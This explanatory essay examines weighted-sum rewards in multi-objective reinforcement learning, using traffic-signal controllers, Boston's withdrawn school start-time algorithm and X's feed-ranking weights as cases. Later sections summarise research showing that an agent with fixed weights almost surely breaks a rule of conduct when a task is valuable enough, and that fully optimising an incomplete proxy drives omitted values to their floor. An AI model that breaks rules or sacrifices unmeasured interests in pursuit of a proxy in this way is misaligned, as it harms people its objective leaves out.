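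They propose that the algorithm compute every policy that could be best under some set of preferences, and that the people responsible choose one after seeing the results. *A Brief Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2023) repeats the argument without limiting it to decisions "of significant importance", as the longer guide did. It says only that engineers can't have this responsibility "in practical settings".

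One reply is that somebody has to decide, and a written weight lets others see the decision. The junction can run only one policy at a time, so a council that picks plan B from a menu has accepted B's trade-off between drivers and pedestrians, even if nobody writes it down as a number. Older methods contain trade-offs as well. One conventional system in the Manchester study gives green to the longest queue, and it kept pedestrians waiting for more than three minutes in normal traffic. That system has no weight to dispute, whereas with an explicit weight, a pedestrians' association could at least ask for a different number.

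Choosing from a menu still requires judgement, as the reply says. But inspecting a weight is little use if nobody knows its effect, and the Manchester delay reward shows how misleading an equal split can be. The council would need to see the waiting times that result from each weight, which is more or less what Hayes and colleagues ask for. They also want the objectives kept separate afterwards, so that someone who asks why a robot broke a vase can learn that swerving would have raised the risk of hitting the dog by half a percentage point. If the system stored only one total, that person could learn only that swerving scored 3.451 lower, and publishing the weights wouldn't make that answer much more useful.

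Neither side says much about who should choose among the options. A government can understand the options and still choose badly for the people who bear the cost.

### School start times in Boston

Boston came close to following this advice in 2017. The city's school district commissioned researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to build an algorithm that would choose each school's start time. The algorithm scored timetables with a weighted sum of costs, including those of buses and of early high-school starts, though it searched for one timetable instead of learning a policy as a reinforcement learning system would. Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin (2019) report in *From School Buses to Start Times* that the district set the weights. The researchers explored tens of thousands of trade-offs, and officials could compare timetables by their effects before choosing one.

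The old timetable was hard to defend. It dated mostly from 1990. Medical evidence favours later starts for teenagers, but 74% of high-school students started before 8:00. Bertsimas and colleagues found that high-school students from poorer families were more likely than others to start before 7:30, and that elementary schools in wealthier neighbourhoods started later.

To measure what people wanted, the district first asked parents and staff to rate every start time between 7:00 and 9:30. The analysts rescaled each person's ratings so that the favourite time scored 1 and the least favourite 0, much like the per-person rule at the junction. They averaged these scores within each school, counting parents twice as much as staff (a ratio the district chose), and then weighted each school by its enrolment.

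Schools with more disadvantaged students had lower response rates. Weighting by enrolment kept those schools from counting for less, but the opinions of parents who hadn't replied were still missing. To steady the averages, the analysts gave every school three imaginary parents who held the average views of all parents surveyed. At a school where only three real parents replied, half of the parents' score would have come from this citywide average, which mostly reflected schools where more people had answered. Bertsimas and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't tell from the survey whether families with different incomes, and so different working hours, wanted different times for their younger children.

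It did show that parents disagreed, even within a single school, and that small gains in average satisfaction could require dozens of extra buses. So the district turned to broader goals drawn from public consultation. It wanted more high-school students to start after 8:00, fewer elementary pupils to finish after 4:00, priority for schools with many special-education students, and savings on buses to spend in classrooms. It also wanted an equitable result. One way to express that in the formula is to penalize the squared difference between the average costs of two sets of schools. Because the penalty compares averages, a small group of schools matters as much as a large one.

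The chosen timetable did very well on the stated goals. The share of high-school students starting before 8:00 would have fallen from 74% to 6%, and the share of elementary pupils finishing after 4:00 from 33% to 15%. It would have saved up to an estimated $18 million. The school committee unanimously approved the underlying policy.

Then families saw the new timetable, which would have changed start times at 105 of the 125 schools, according to Mission Hill Gazette's *BPS will not implement new start times after blowback from parents, community* (2018). Jamaica Plain News named three schools in one neighbourhood that would have started at least two hours earlier. In WHDH's *Boston schools cancel new start times amid pushback*, a father said that a two o'clock dismissal would make it very hard for his wife to go back to work. The superintendent, Tommy Chang, withdrew the timetable on 22 December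 2017. He wrote in a letter, printed in full in Dorchester Reporter's *BPS will not implement new bell times after community rebuke*, that the shifts caused "a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended".

The general shift toward early elementary dismissals came from the objectives rather than their weights. The goal of having fewer elementary pupils finish after 4:00 treated a 2:00 finish as just as good as a 3:30 finish, so it did not penalize very early dismissals. Bus scheduling probably contributed too. Each bus serves several schools every morning, so if the high schools give up the early slots, other schools have to take them or the district needs more buses. This constraint comes from the size of the fleet, and a different weight could change only how much the district would spend to relieve it.

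Limiting disruption could have been an objective. The technical appendix lists a penalty for moving a school from its current time among the possibilities the researchers explored with the district, but it is not one of the plan's broad goals. If the penalty had any weight in the final timetable, that weight was too low to keep most schools at their current times. A higher weight would have meant fewer changes, but it would also have protected a timetable the district considered unfair. Nobody knows whether a compromise would have satisfied the protesters.

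QUEST, a parents' group, also collected complaints that the district had relied on a computer algorithm instead of engaging respectfully with parents, and reported that civil rights groups rejected the claim that early starts would produce equity. No set of weights would answer the first complaint, which is about how the district made the decision. The civil rights groups may well be right about families with inflexible jobs, but the survey did not settle that question, and the district never put the timetable into effect.

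Bertsimas and colleagues instead describe the withdrawal as a delay that gave the district time to adjust the weights and constraints, and say that the families' concerns can be added to the formula as further objectives. They argue that an algorithm lets leaders decide by a standard the community has agreed on rather than by the whims of special interests. The protests suggest that the community had agreed on the broad goals but not on the burdens that meeting them would place on particular families.

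Keeping the old timetable, which nobody had recently chosen, also prolonged its burden on some families. According to the Dorchester Reporter, the teachers' union welcomed the withdrawal but called it difficult news for schools that ran from 9:30 until after 4:10 and for families who had looked forward to later high-school starts.

### Weights in a social media feed

Social media companies also use weighted sums to decide which posts to show, and outsiders know much less about these sums. In 2023 Twitter, now called X, published part of the code behind its "For you" feed. The system predicts how likely a reader is to like, reply to or repost each post, among other actions, and takes a weighted sum of the probabilities. Posts with higher totals appear higher in the feed.

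Jeff Allen, a former data scientist at Facebook, found the weights in a file that accompanied the code. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, reports that a like was worth half a repost, a reply was worth 27 reposts, and a reply that the post's author answered was worth 75. Suppose a reader has a 50% chance of liking one post and a 2% chance of replying to another. Ignoring everything else, the first post scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and the second scores 0.02 × 27 = 0.54, so the second ranks higher. The first post's author loses an audience, and readers who prefer posts like the first have to scroll further to find them.

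The weight on replies doesn't show whether the feed favours quarrels. Quarrels attract replies, but so do requests for advice, and the weight doesn't show which kind of post the system predicts people will answer. The NYU centre notes that the release left out the data and important parts of the prediction models. More hopeful inferences have the same gap. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* welcomes the high weight on negative feedback, such as clicking "not interested in this tweet", because readers can then improve their own feeds. This works only if their clicks change the system's predictions by enough.

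The 2023 numbers are out of date. The Knight institute observes that platforms often adjust such weights, and Twitter had already updated the file once by the time the institute wrote. In January 2026 X released code for a newer system, in which a language-model-style network makes the predictions from each reader's history. The system still adds up the predictions with weights, but according to heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm*, X did not publish the weights' values. Readers of the code can tell that a reply raises a post's score and a block lowers it, but they can't tell whether one block cancels two replies or two hundred. Researchers quoted in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) doubted that the release would help anyone understand how X now works.

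Parents in Boston could object without knowing the weights, because the district published a start time for every school and they could see how it would affect their day. X's users have no such list and each see only one feed, so an author whose audience shrinks after the weights change can't easily tell whether the change was the reason.

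## Which compromises can a weighted sum not select, and what can replace it?

Some compromises never come out best in a weighted sum, whatever the weights, even though no other plan is better for everyone. Suppose the council that owns the invented junction can choose among three plans for the lights, all with the same fuel costs. The figures are each group's total delay in minutes per day.

| Plan | Drivers' delay | Pedestrians' delay | Delay of the worse-off group |
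|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers-first | 100 | 400 | 400 |
| Middle | 260 | 260 | 260 |
| Pedestrians-first | 400 | 100 | 400 |

One plan Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. A plan is Pareto-optimal if no available plan dominates it. The middle plan would dominate a plan with 280 minutes for drivers and 300 for pedestrians, so nobody would have a reason to choose the dominated plan. The three plans in the table are all Pareto-optimal, because switching between any two saves time for one group and delays the other. A council that wanted to protect whichever group fares worse would pick the middle plan.

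### Why no weights select the middle plan

Let w be the weight on drivers' delay and 1 − w the weight on pedestrians' delay. The total costs are

drivers-first: 100w + 400(1 − w) = 400 − 300w

middle: 260w + 260(1 − w) = 260

pedestrians-first: 400w + 100(1 − w) = 100 + 300w

The costs of drivers-first and pedestrians-first always add up to 500, so at least one of them is 250 or less. The middle plan always costs 260, so the weighted sum never selects it. An engineer looking for a compromise by adjusting w would get pedestrians-first at every value below 0.5 and drivers-first at every value above it, and might conclude that no compromise exists.

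The reason is visible on a graph where each plan is a point, with drivers' delay on one axis and pedestrians' delay on the other. The weights set the slope of a ruler, and the plan with the lowest weighted delay is the first point the ruler touches as it slides away from the zero corner. The middle plan lies slightly beyond the line that joins the two outer plans, so the ruler always reaches an outer plan first. *Scalar reward is not enough* describes such plans as lying in concave regions of the Pareto front, the set of all Pareto-optimal plans. If the middle plan caused only 240 minutes of delay for each group, it would lie on the near side of the line and win for any w between about 0.47 and 0.53.

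In the mining example from Roijers and colleagues, suppose the owner can dig for one mineral, for another, or at a site that holds smaller amounts of both. The owner may prefer the mixed site because it partly satisfies clients with different interests. But if that site holds too little ore, it won't have the highest market value, whatever the prices.

Someone who accepts the per-minute rule could reasonably defend the weighted sum for rejecting the middle plan, since that plan totals 520 minutes and the others total 500 each. But a council that would accept 20 extra minutes for an even split can't express that preference with weights on the two totals.

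### Taking turns

The council could also alternate daily between the drivers-first and pedestrians-first plans. Each group would then average 250 minutes a day, 10 minutes less than under the middle plan.

Roijers and colleagues adapt a similar example from White (1982), with three actions whose rewards are (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). Alternating between the first two is better on both objectives than always taking the third, provided the discount factor is above 0.5. The discount factor matters because rewards for one objective start a step later. At the junction, the group that starts with a bad day gains from alternation only if a minute tomorrow counts for more than 87.5% of a minute today.

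Tossing a coin each morning gives the same long-run averages as taking turns. Roijers and colleagues show that if people accept this kind of mixing, designers can get every Pareto-optimal combination of averages by mixing policies that some weights select. Once turn-taking is available, the middle plan is no longer Pareto-optimal when judged by averages. But the weights don't produce turn-taking on their own. At w = 0.5, drivers-first every day, pedestrians-first every day and any mixture of the two earn the same reward, so training could settle on any of them unless someone chooses turn-taking and builds it in.

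Alternating the plans from day to day may not be fair, because one group still suffers 400 minutes of delay each day. For people who use the junction daily, good and bad days even out. But someone who walks to a single hospital appointment on a drivers-first day doesn't benefit from the next day's plan.

Hayes and colleagues distinguish two ways of scoring a policy, which correspond to these two situations. The scalarised expected return averages the outcomes over many runs and then scores the average. The expected scalarised return scores each run and then averages the scores. If the score is the delay of the worse-off group, taking turns beats the middle plan's 260 under the scalarised expected return, where it gets 250, but loses under the expected scalarised return, where it gets 400. With a weighted sum, the two methods give the same result, so designers who use one may never notice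 that there is a choice.

Hayes and colleagues illustrate the distinction with a commuter. If the employer is flexible, occasional late arrivals don't matter if the commuter is usually on time, so the reward should score averages. If the employer fines every late arrival, each journey has to go well. Mixing can also be unacceptable in itself. Roijers and colleagues doubt that a doctor should toss a coin to choose a treatment, and Hayes and colleagues would rule out any dam policy that sometimes opens the gates and floods a nearby town.

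The length of a run is a choice too. If the council could swap plans at noon, and each half-day brought half of a plan's delay, each group's delay would total 250 minutes every day. The case for the middle plan would then depend on people who cross only in the morning or only in the afternoon.

### Limits on one group's delay

The council could cap pedestrians' delay instead of weighting it. Suppose it looks for the plan that delays drivers least while keeping pedestrians' delay to 300 minutes or less. Drivers-first exceeds the limit, and the middle plan delays drivers less than pedestrians-first does, so the council would choose the middle plan. Roijers and colleagues point out that a limit takes absolute precedence over the other objectives. Any policy that meets it ranks above any that doesn't, however well the other policy does on everything else.

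Standard learning algorithms still need a single number, so a common method turns the limit into a price that changes during training. (Some developers of language models also change weights in the course of training.) With D for drivers' delay and W for pedestrians' delay, the algorithm minimises

D + λ(W − 300)

where λ, the multiplier, starts at zero. The algorithm trains for a while at the current λ and then measures W. If W is above 300, it raises λ in proportion to the excess. If W is below 300, it lowers λ in the same way, though never below zero. Then it trains again. When many policies are available and their costs vary smoothly, λ can settle at a price just high enough to enforce the limit.

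With the three plans, λ never settles. At λ = 0 the best plan is drivers-first, which exceeds the limit by 100 minutes, so λ rises. Once λ passes 1, pedestrians-first becomes the best plan. It is 200 minutes under the limit, so λ falls back below 1 and drivers-first is best again. The middle plan is never chosen, because at any fixed λ the cost is a weighted sum, and no weighted sum selects that plan.

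In the long run, the algorithm spends two rounds on drivers-first for every round on pedestrians-first. That averages 200 minutes for drivers and 300 for pedestrians, so the limit holds on average, but pedestrians suffer 400 minutes in two of every three rounds. A designer who stopped training during a drivers-first round would install that policy and break the limit every day. If the limit has to hold daily, the designer needs to check each candidate policy against it.

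Choosing 300 as the limit is also a value judgement. With a limit of 400 the council would get drivers-first, and with a limit of 250 it would get pedestrians-first. A limit also gives no credit for improvement beyond it, so cutting pedestrians' delay from 299 minutes to 100 would be rejected if it added one minute to drivers' delay.

### Strict priorities

A strict priority ordering, also called a lexicographic ordering, considers the second objective only when options tie on the first, just as alphabetical order considers the second letter only when the first letters match. The council would get the pedestrians-first plan if pedestrians' delay had priority, and the drivers-first plan if drivers' delay did. To get the middle plan, the designer would have to add a threshold, for example by treating all pedestrian delays up to 300 minutes as equally good, and that brings back the limit.

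If reducing pedestrians' delay takes strict priority, a plan that delays drivers by 5,000 minutes and pedestrians by 99 would beat the pedestrians-first plan, which delays drivers by 400 and pedestrians by 100. Drivers would lose another 4,600 minutes to save pedestrians one. Few people would want such a strict priority for waiting times, though many might accept one that put preventing deaths ahead of reducing delays.

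According to *Scalar reward is not enough*, no scalar value can represent a lexicographic ordering in general. On a fixed list of plans, however, a heavy enough weight has the same effect. Among the three plans, the weighted sum selects pedestrians-first whenever pedestrians' delay has a higher weight than drivers' delay. The difficulty comes when the stakes rise after the weights are fixed.

Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, analyse this problem with a model of an agent that must sometimes choose between completing a task and obeying a rule of conduct. If the weights are fixed and the task has any positive weight, a sufficiently valuable task makes the agent almost certain to break the rule, even in situations where people never reward breaking it. A hard prohibition avoids this, but Brennan and colleagues add that a mistaken prohibition can also do harm, and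 that an agent can't unlearn it through experience. For example, a rule that traffic lights must never hold pedestrians for more than two minutes would usually protect them, but it would also hold up a line of fire engines that needed longer than that to pass.

### Penalties that grow with delay

Limits and priorities treat the two groups differently, while other rules treat them alike and give extra importance to large delays, whoever suffers them. Lower values are better in every row of this table except the last.

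| Rule | Drivers-first | Middle | Pedestrians-first | Taking turns, scored on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of delays | 500 | 520 | 500 | 500 |
| Sum of squared delays | 170,000 | 135,200 | 170,000 | 125,000 |
| Delay of the worse-off group | 400 | 260 | 400 | 250 |
| Nash product, from a baseline of 500 | 40,000 | 57,600 | 40,000 | 62,500 |

When each day is scored separately, taking turns gets the same scores as the outer plans. Every rule except the plain sum therefore ranks the middle plan above taking turns if each day has to be fair, but below it if only the average matters.

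Squaring works because each extra minute of delay adds more to the total than the one before. Under drivers-first, one more minute for pedestrians adds 801 (401² − 400²), while one more minute for drivers adds 201. The rule therefore gives the pedestrians' minute about four times as much weight, and this ratio shrinks as the two delays become more equal. The exponent determines how strong this effect is, and there is no mathematical reason it should be 2. The outer plans still win narrowly with an exponent of 1.2, but the middle plan wins with 1.3.

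Squaring a group's total does not protect any one member of the group. For that, the designer would have to square each person's wait. Ten pedestrians who wait one minute each would then cost 10, and one pedestrian who waits ten minutes would cost 100. The controller can receive this penalty step by step, because a wait that grows from t minutes to t + 1 adds

(t + 1)² − t² = 2t + 1

The penalty for the next minute depends on how long the person has already waited, so the controller needs to observe each person's waiting time. A sensor that only counts people cannot provide this.

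Such a formula is easy to get wrong. In *Deep Reinforcement Q-Learning for Intelligent Traffic Signal Control with Partial Detection*, Ducrocq and Farhi (2021) proposed a reward based on "total squared delay", meant to be fair among vehicles by favouring many short delays over a few long ones. They define a vehicle's delay at each moment as 1 − v/v_max, where v is its speed and v_max is the speed limit, so a stationary car's delay is 1. The square of this is (1 − v/v_max)², but the printed formula is 1 − (v/v_max)². Under the printed formula, two cars at half the speed limit are penalised 0.75 each, or 1.5 together, while one stationary car and one at full speed are penalised 1 together. With the correct square, the two slow cars' total would be 0.5. If Ducrocq and Farhi's software follows the printed formula, their reward favours concentrating the delay on one car. Even the correct square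 would penalise a stationary car's tenth minute no more than its first, because it depends only on current speed.

### Extreme waits on a campus street

*DeCoR* (Poudel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a street-control system that penalises extreme waits more directly. The designers wanted to prevent a controller from achieving good average flow while a few people waited extremely long. They simulated a 750-metre street on an American university campus, with 2,223 pedestrians and 202 vehicles an hour. One learning system decided where to put pedestrian crossings, and another controlled the lights at the crossings and at the street's one junction.

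The reward builds on an existing measure that multiplies the longest current wait at a location by the number of people or vehicles queuing there. Poudel and colleagues calculate it separately for vehicles and pedestrians, at the junction and at each crossing. They combine the crossings into one vehicle term and one pedestrian term, leaving four terms. They replace each term Q with a penalty of the form e^(βQ), where β sets how steeply the penalty rises. The reward is minus the sum of the four penalties.

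To test the exponential penalty, they kept the crossings fixed and trained the lights with three versions of the reward. Compared with the original measure, a linear penalty cut total waiting by 50.3% for vehicles and 5.9% for pedestrians. It cut the longest vehicle wait by 21.6% but barely changed the longest pedestrian wait. The exponential penalty cut total waiting by 54.6% for vehicles and 15.1% for pedestrians, and the longest waits by 31.8% and 17.8%. Most of the benefit to pedestrians appeared only with the steeper penalty, and shortening the longest waits did not increase total waiting.

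The original measure already included the longest wait, so the experiment compares a steeper penalty on extremes with a milder one rather than with no penalty. It also covers only one simulated street. The exponential applies to the longest wait multiplied by the number of people waiting, not to each person's wait. That product is 100 for a lone pedestrian who has waited 100 seconds, and also for 20 pedestrians among whom the longest wait is five seconds, so the lone pedestrian gets no special protection.

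Choosing the coefficients still requires value judgements. Each of the four terms has its own weight, and β is a fifth number to choose. Of the three plans, the middle one has the lowest penalty e^(βD) + e^(βW) when β = 0.01, at 26.9 compared with 57.3 for the outer plans. When β = 0.0005, the outer plans have the lower penalty, at 2.273 compared with 2.278 for the middle plan.

### Putting the worse-off group first

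As the exponent on delay rises, the largest delay increasingly dominates the total. In the limit, only the worse-off group counts, and the rule selects the plan with the best outcome for that group. This rule, often called maximin, selects the middle plan. It would still do so if the council found a fourth plan with delays of 100 minutes for drivers and 261 for pedestrians, because the largest delay would be one minute longer than under the middle plan, even though drivers would save 160 minutes.

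Roijers and colleagues describe a related but more flexible function, the Tchebycheff function. It measures how far each group falls short of an ideal outcome, here 100 minutes for each group, and multiplies each shortfall by a weight. The best plan is the one whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest, after adding a tiny multiple of the weighted total to break ties. With equal weights, and ignoring the tie-breaker, the outer plans score 150 and the middle plan scores 80. The middle plan wins whenever the weight on drivers is between about 0.35 and 0.65. Every Pareto-optimal policy is best under this function for some set of weights, so it can select the compromises that a weighted sum cannot, but people still have to choose the weights.

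Hayes and colleagues discuss a weaker test, Lorenz dominance, which compares plans by the worse-off group's outcome and by the total. A plan passes unless another is at least as good on both measures and better on one. The middle plan is better for the worse-off group and the outer plans have the lower total, so all three pass. The test would reject all three only if averages counted, because taking turns gives an average delay of 250 for the worse-off group and an average total of 500. Because the test avoids a strong judgement about equality, it often leaves the decision open.

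All these rules make learning harder, because the best next action can depend on what has already happened. Roijers and colleagues give an example in which the totals for two objectives can only grow and the score is the smaller total. The system can take a final action that adds (4, 4) or one that adds (0, 5). If its totals so far are (5, 0), it should take (0, 5) and finish at (5, 5), because (4, 4) would leave it at (9, 4). If its totals are (3, 3), it should take (4, 4). A controller that tracks only the current queue can't tell such cases apart, so it must also track the day's delays, which makes the learning problem larger and sometimes too large to solve.

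### Multiplying the groups' benefits

The Nash product multiplies the groups' utilities, meaning their benefits compared with some baseline, instead of adding them. Suppose the junction's old lights caused each group 500 minutes of delay a day. Drivers-first then saves drivers 400 minutes and pedestrians 100, for a product of 40,000. The middle plan saves each group 240 minutes, for a product of 57,600.

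Because the benefits are multiplied, doubling one group's benefit exactly makes up for halving the other's, and a plan that leaves either group no better off than the baseline scores zero. The choice of units doesn't affect the ranking, since measuring pedestrians' savings in seconds instead of minutes would multiply every plan's score by 60. A designer therefore doesn't need the conversion rate between groups that a weighted sum requires.

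The baseline takes over much of that role. If it is b minutes for each group, the outer plans score (b − 100)(b − 400) and the middle plan scores (b − 260)². The middle plan wins for any baseline between 400 and 1,380 minutes. Above 1,380 the outer plans win, because both groups' savings are then so large that the difference between them has little effect on the score. A council that took the old lights as its baseline would also accept any unfairness in them. If the old lights had been much worse for pedestrians than for drivers, pedestrians could still wait longer than drivers even after a large saving.

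### Choosing after training

The council may not know which of these rules it agrees with until it sees some results. Designers can train a set of policies and let people choose afterwards, as Hayes and colleagues recommend. Roijers and colleagues argue that weighing hypothetical trade-offs can be much harder than choosing among actual alternatives, which is why decision analysts usually present the alternatives before asking about preferences.

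The council can choose only from the plans the algorithm returns. Many algorithms compute a convex coverage set, which contains a best policy for every possible set of weights. At the junction, this set contains only the two outer plans, so the council would never see the middle one. That is enough if people are willing to take turns, since they can alternate between the outer plans, but if they want one fixed plan, they need a Pareto coverage set, which would contain all three. Roijers and colleagues warn that this set can be prohibitively large and full of policies that barely differ. Some algorithms therefore leave out a policy if another comes within a chosen margin of it on every objective. Setting that margin means judging which differences people would care about.

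The objectives also limit the choice. Hayes and colleagues imagine a traffic system that treats a district's pollution as one objective. When people inspect a map of the results, they find high pollution around a school. No policy in the set was trained to take the school into account, so the designers have to split pollution into two objectives, one for the district and one for sensitive places, and compute the set again. Choosing a policy after computing the set made the mistake visible in this example, but only because somebody looked at a map as well as the total.

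### Does one number suffice?

The three plans are evidence only against weighted sums of the two delays, though people sometimes take them as evidence against scalar rewards in general. If the designer knows that the council wants to minimise squared delays each day, the controller can receive the scalar −(D² + W²) at the end of the day as its only reward, and this reward selects the middle plan.

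David Silver and his colleagues, as quoted in *Scalar reward is not enough*, regard methods for several objectives as solutions to special cases. They say such solutions don't usually generalise, while a method that maximises cumulative reward will also solve the special cases. Their critics reply that a single reward is itself the special case, in which the number of rewards is one. A method for many rewards therefore also covers a single reward, but not vice versa.

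The critics also consider an objection from biology. Natural selection favours only reproductive success, yet it produced animals with separate drives such as hunger and thirst, so a system trained on one number might similarly develop several objectives. The critics accept that this is conceivable but think it more practical to build the objectives in than to wait for a system to develop them. That is a sensible engineering argument, but it leaves open whether one number could suffice in principle.

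*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* proves when a scalar reward can express a person's preferences. The theorem is about preferences between histories, which are complete records of what happened, and between lotteries over histories. Four of its five conditions come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Given any two lotteries, the person must prefer one or be indifferent between them (completeness), and their preferences must not form a circle (transitivity). If they prefer A to B, they must also prefer a coin toss between A and C to the same toss between B and C, whatever C is and however biased the coin (independence). If B ranks between A and C, some lottery between A and C must be exactly as good as B (continuity).

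If these four conditions hold, a single numerical reward is enough, provided it can depend on the whole history. The reward after each step is the change in the value of the history so far. The fifth condition, temporal γ-indifference, allows the reward to depend on the latest step alone. It requires that adding the same step to the start of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a fixed factor between 0 and 1. By the theorem, a person's preferences meet all five conditions if and only if some reward that depends only on the latest step, with a suitable discount factor, ranks everything as that person does.

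Squared delays break the fifth condition. Suppose the afternoon can bring either 100 minutes of delay for drivers or 90 for pedestrians. Considered alone, delaying pedestrians is better, because 90² = 8,100 is less than 100² = 10,000. But if pedestrians were already delayed 300 minutes in the morning, delaying them another 90 minutes makes the day's total of squared delays 390² = 152,100, while delaying drivers makes it 300² + 100² = 100,000, so the ranking reverses. A designer can fix this by making the reward depend on the morning's delays too, so fairness within each day is compatible with a scalar reward.

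A scalar reward cannot express a preference for fairness on average. Someone who is indifferent between the outer plans but prefers a fair coin toss between them to either one for certain violates independence, and no scalar reward will reproduce that preference. Limits on averages can also violate independence, as *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* shows with a small invented example. The three plans show it too. With a limit of 300 minutes on pedestrians' average delay, the council prefers the middle plan to drivers-first, which breaks the limit. Suppose each of those two plans now has a 50% chance of being replaced by pedestrians-first. The lottery with the middle plan averages 330 minutes for drivers and 180 for pedestrians, and the lottery with drivers-first averages 250 for each. Both lotteries meet the limit, so the council's preference reverses in favor of the one with drivers-first,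 which delays drivers less.

Strict priorities violate continuity, because no gain to drivers can make up for even a tiny chance of a longer delay to pedestrians. A council that cannot compare some harms violates completeness.

The theorem doesn't settle whether this counts against the council or against the conditions, which is a philosophical question. A defender of independence can say that the council's choice between two plans shouldn't depend on a third plan that may replace either of them. The council can reply that it cares about how burdens are spread over all possible days, and that the third plan changes the spread. Limits on average pollution or average waiting times are ordinary public policy, and it would be odd to call them irrational because they violate a condition about lotteries.

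Even where a suitable number exists, someone has to find it before training. *Scalar reward is not enough* argues that the people who specify a reward can't be expected to get it right first time, and that their priorities will change anyway. If the council lowers its limit from 300 minutes to 250, a designer who recorded the two delays separately can see at once that pedestrians-first is the only one of the three plans that complies. With only the totals of 500, 520 and 500, the designer would have to rerun the simulations.

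## What happens to a group that the reward leaves out?

Plans X and Y, the two ways of running the invented junction under the reward −(F + 0.5 D), also differ in how long pedestrians wait. Suppose pedestrians wait a total of 30 minutes a day under plan X and 90 under plan Y, because Y switches between the two roads so often that it rarely leaves time for them to cross. If each minute of pedestrian waiting has weight v, the total penalty is 90 + 30v for plan X and 85 + 90v for plan Y.

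| Value of a pedestrian's minute | Cost of plan X | Cost of plan Y | Chosen plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (left out) | 90.00 | 85.00 | Y |
| 5 cents | 91.50 | 89.50 | Y |
| 10 cents | 93.00 | 94.00 | X |
| 50 cents | 105.00 | 130.00 | X |

Each day, plan Y gains drivers $5 after fuel but takes an hour from pedestrians, so plan X is better if a pedestrian's time is worth more than 5 / 60 of a dollar, or about 8 cents, a minute. That is $5 an hour, a sixth of what the reward allows for drivers' time. Anyone who thinks a pedestrian's time is worth even a fifth of a driver's would therefore want plan X, but the controller picks plan Y.

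The controller would still pick plan Y if pedestrians waited 900 minutes. Nothing in the training pushes it to delay pedestrians, but because their waiting has a weight of zero, even a tiny saving for drivers outweighs any delay to them.

### Missing from the reward, the sensors or the simulator

Pedestrians can be missing from three parts of the system, and each gap prevents something different.

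If a group is missing only from the reward, the reward doesn't train the controller to serve them. But the simulator still includes them, so an engineer can log their waiting times and notice the problem before anyone installs the lights.

If the sensors don't detect pedestrians, a term for them in the reward helps less than it seems to. The simulator records how long everyone has waited, so the designer can include W in training, but at the real junction the controller has no data on whether anyone is at the kerb. It can learn a fixed pattern, such as stopping the traffic every 90 seconds, but it can't respond to the people who are there. Partial sensors cause milder versions of this problem. In the Manchester study, Cabrejas Egea and Connaughton told their controller only whether someone had pressed the button, so it received the same input for one person as for a school class. It also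 received only the last 12 seconds of readings, so it couldn't distinguish a wait of 15 seconds from a wait of ten minutes.

If pedestrians are missing from the simulator, nobody can calculate W at all. Training can't reduce it and tests can't reveal it, so the first evidence of harm appears on the street. Cabrejas Egea and Connaughton report that earlier researchers often dismissed pedestrians as unimportant or left them for future work, partly because including them has a large effect on learning. A simulator can also contain some pedestrians and miss others. Poudel and colleagues took pedestrian numbers for their campus street from Wi-Fi logs, which may undercount people who carry no connected device. (People can also disappear inside pooled data, as can happen to a minority of those who rate a language model's answers.)

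A designer can fix a gap in the reward by entering a number, but fixing a gap in the simulator requires a count of the missing people, which nobody has made.

### A model of incomplete rewards

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) ask when an incomplete objective does more harm than good. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but can change the world only through a robot. The robot receives a proxy objective that includes only some of these attributes. It keeps changing the world to increase the proxy, which either reaches its maximum or grows without limit.

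The attributes compete for a shared resource. Formally, a state of the world is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where s lists the attributes and C rises whenever any of them rises. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

In their first theorem, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot's changes settle into a final state, every attribute the proxy leaves out ends up at its floor. If one of those attributes were still above its floor, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resource to raise an attribute in the proxy. That would raise the proxy, so the robot would not have finished. They add that this outcome isn't necessarily bad, since the floor may be tolerable.

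The second theorem gives the condition under which fully optimising an incomplete proxy is harmful. For every level of utility u, meaning the person's overall satisfaction, the possible states at least as good as u must form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to something impossible or worse than u. When this holds, then for every u, every incomplete proxy and every attribute it omits, there is a floor on that attribute low enough that full optimisation eventually brings utility down to u or below. Conversely, if the condition fails, some incomplete proxy can be fully optimised without lowering utility in this way.

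The condition is easier to recognise in a special case that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe. They define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained from a small increase in it, divided by the amount of the resource that the increase uses. The condition holds if each attribute contributes separately to utility and to resource use, if sensitivity never rises and shrinks towards zero as an attribute grows, and if a unit of any attribute always uses at least some minimum amount of the resource. Trades that were worthwhile at the start then stop being worthwhile, but the robot keeps making them.

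Their example is a system that recommends posts. The designer cares about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of these four values, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. This limit represents users' limited attention and the limited space on the screen. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement, because they are easier to measure. We can assume that the system starts with little revenue and engagement, and that diversity and well-being cannot fall below zero.

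| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The squares add up to 100 in every row. Utility rises from 16 to 20, the highest value possible, and then falls to 14.1, below where it started. A designer who tracked only the proxy would see steady improvement.

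In this example, leaving out fewer attributes does less damage. When the proxy includes three attributes and leaves out one, each of the three ends at 5.77 and utility ends at 17.3, compared with 10 when the proxy includes only revenue.

This example can't illustrate the unlimited loss in the second theorem. Its constraint squares each attribute, so lowering well-being from 0 to −5 would use up attention instead of freeing it, and the robot would stop at zero even if well-being could go lower. Waiting time at a kerb has no such stopping point. In the Manchester runs with equal weights on delay, pedestrians waited until roughly the end of the simulation, much as if the reward had left them out.

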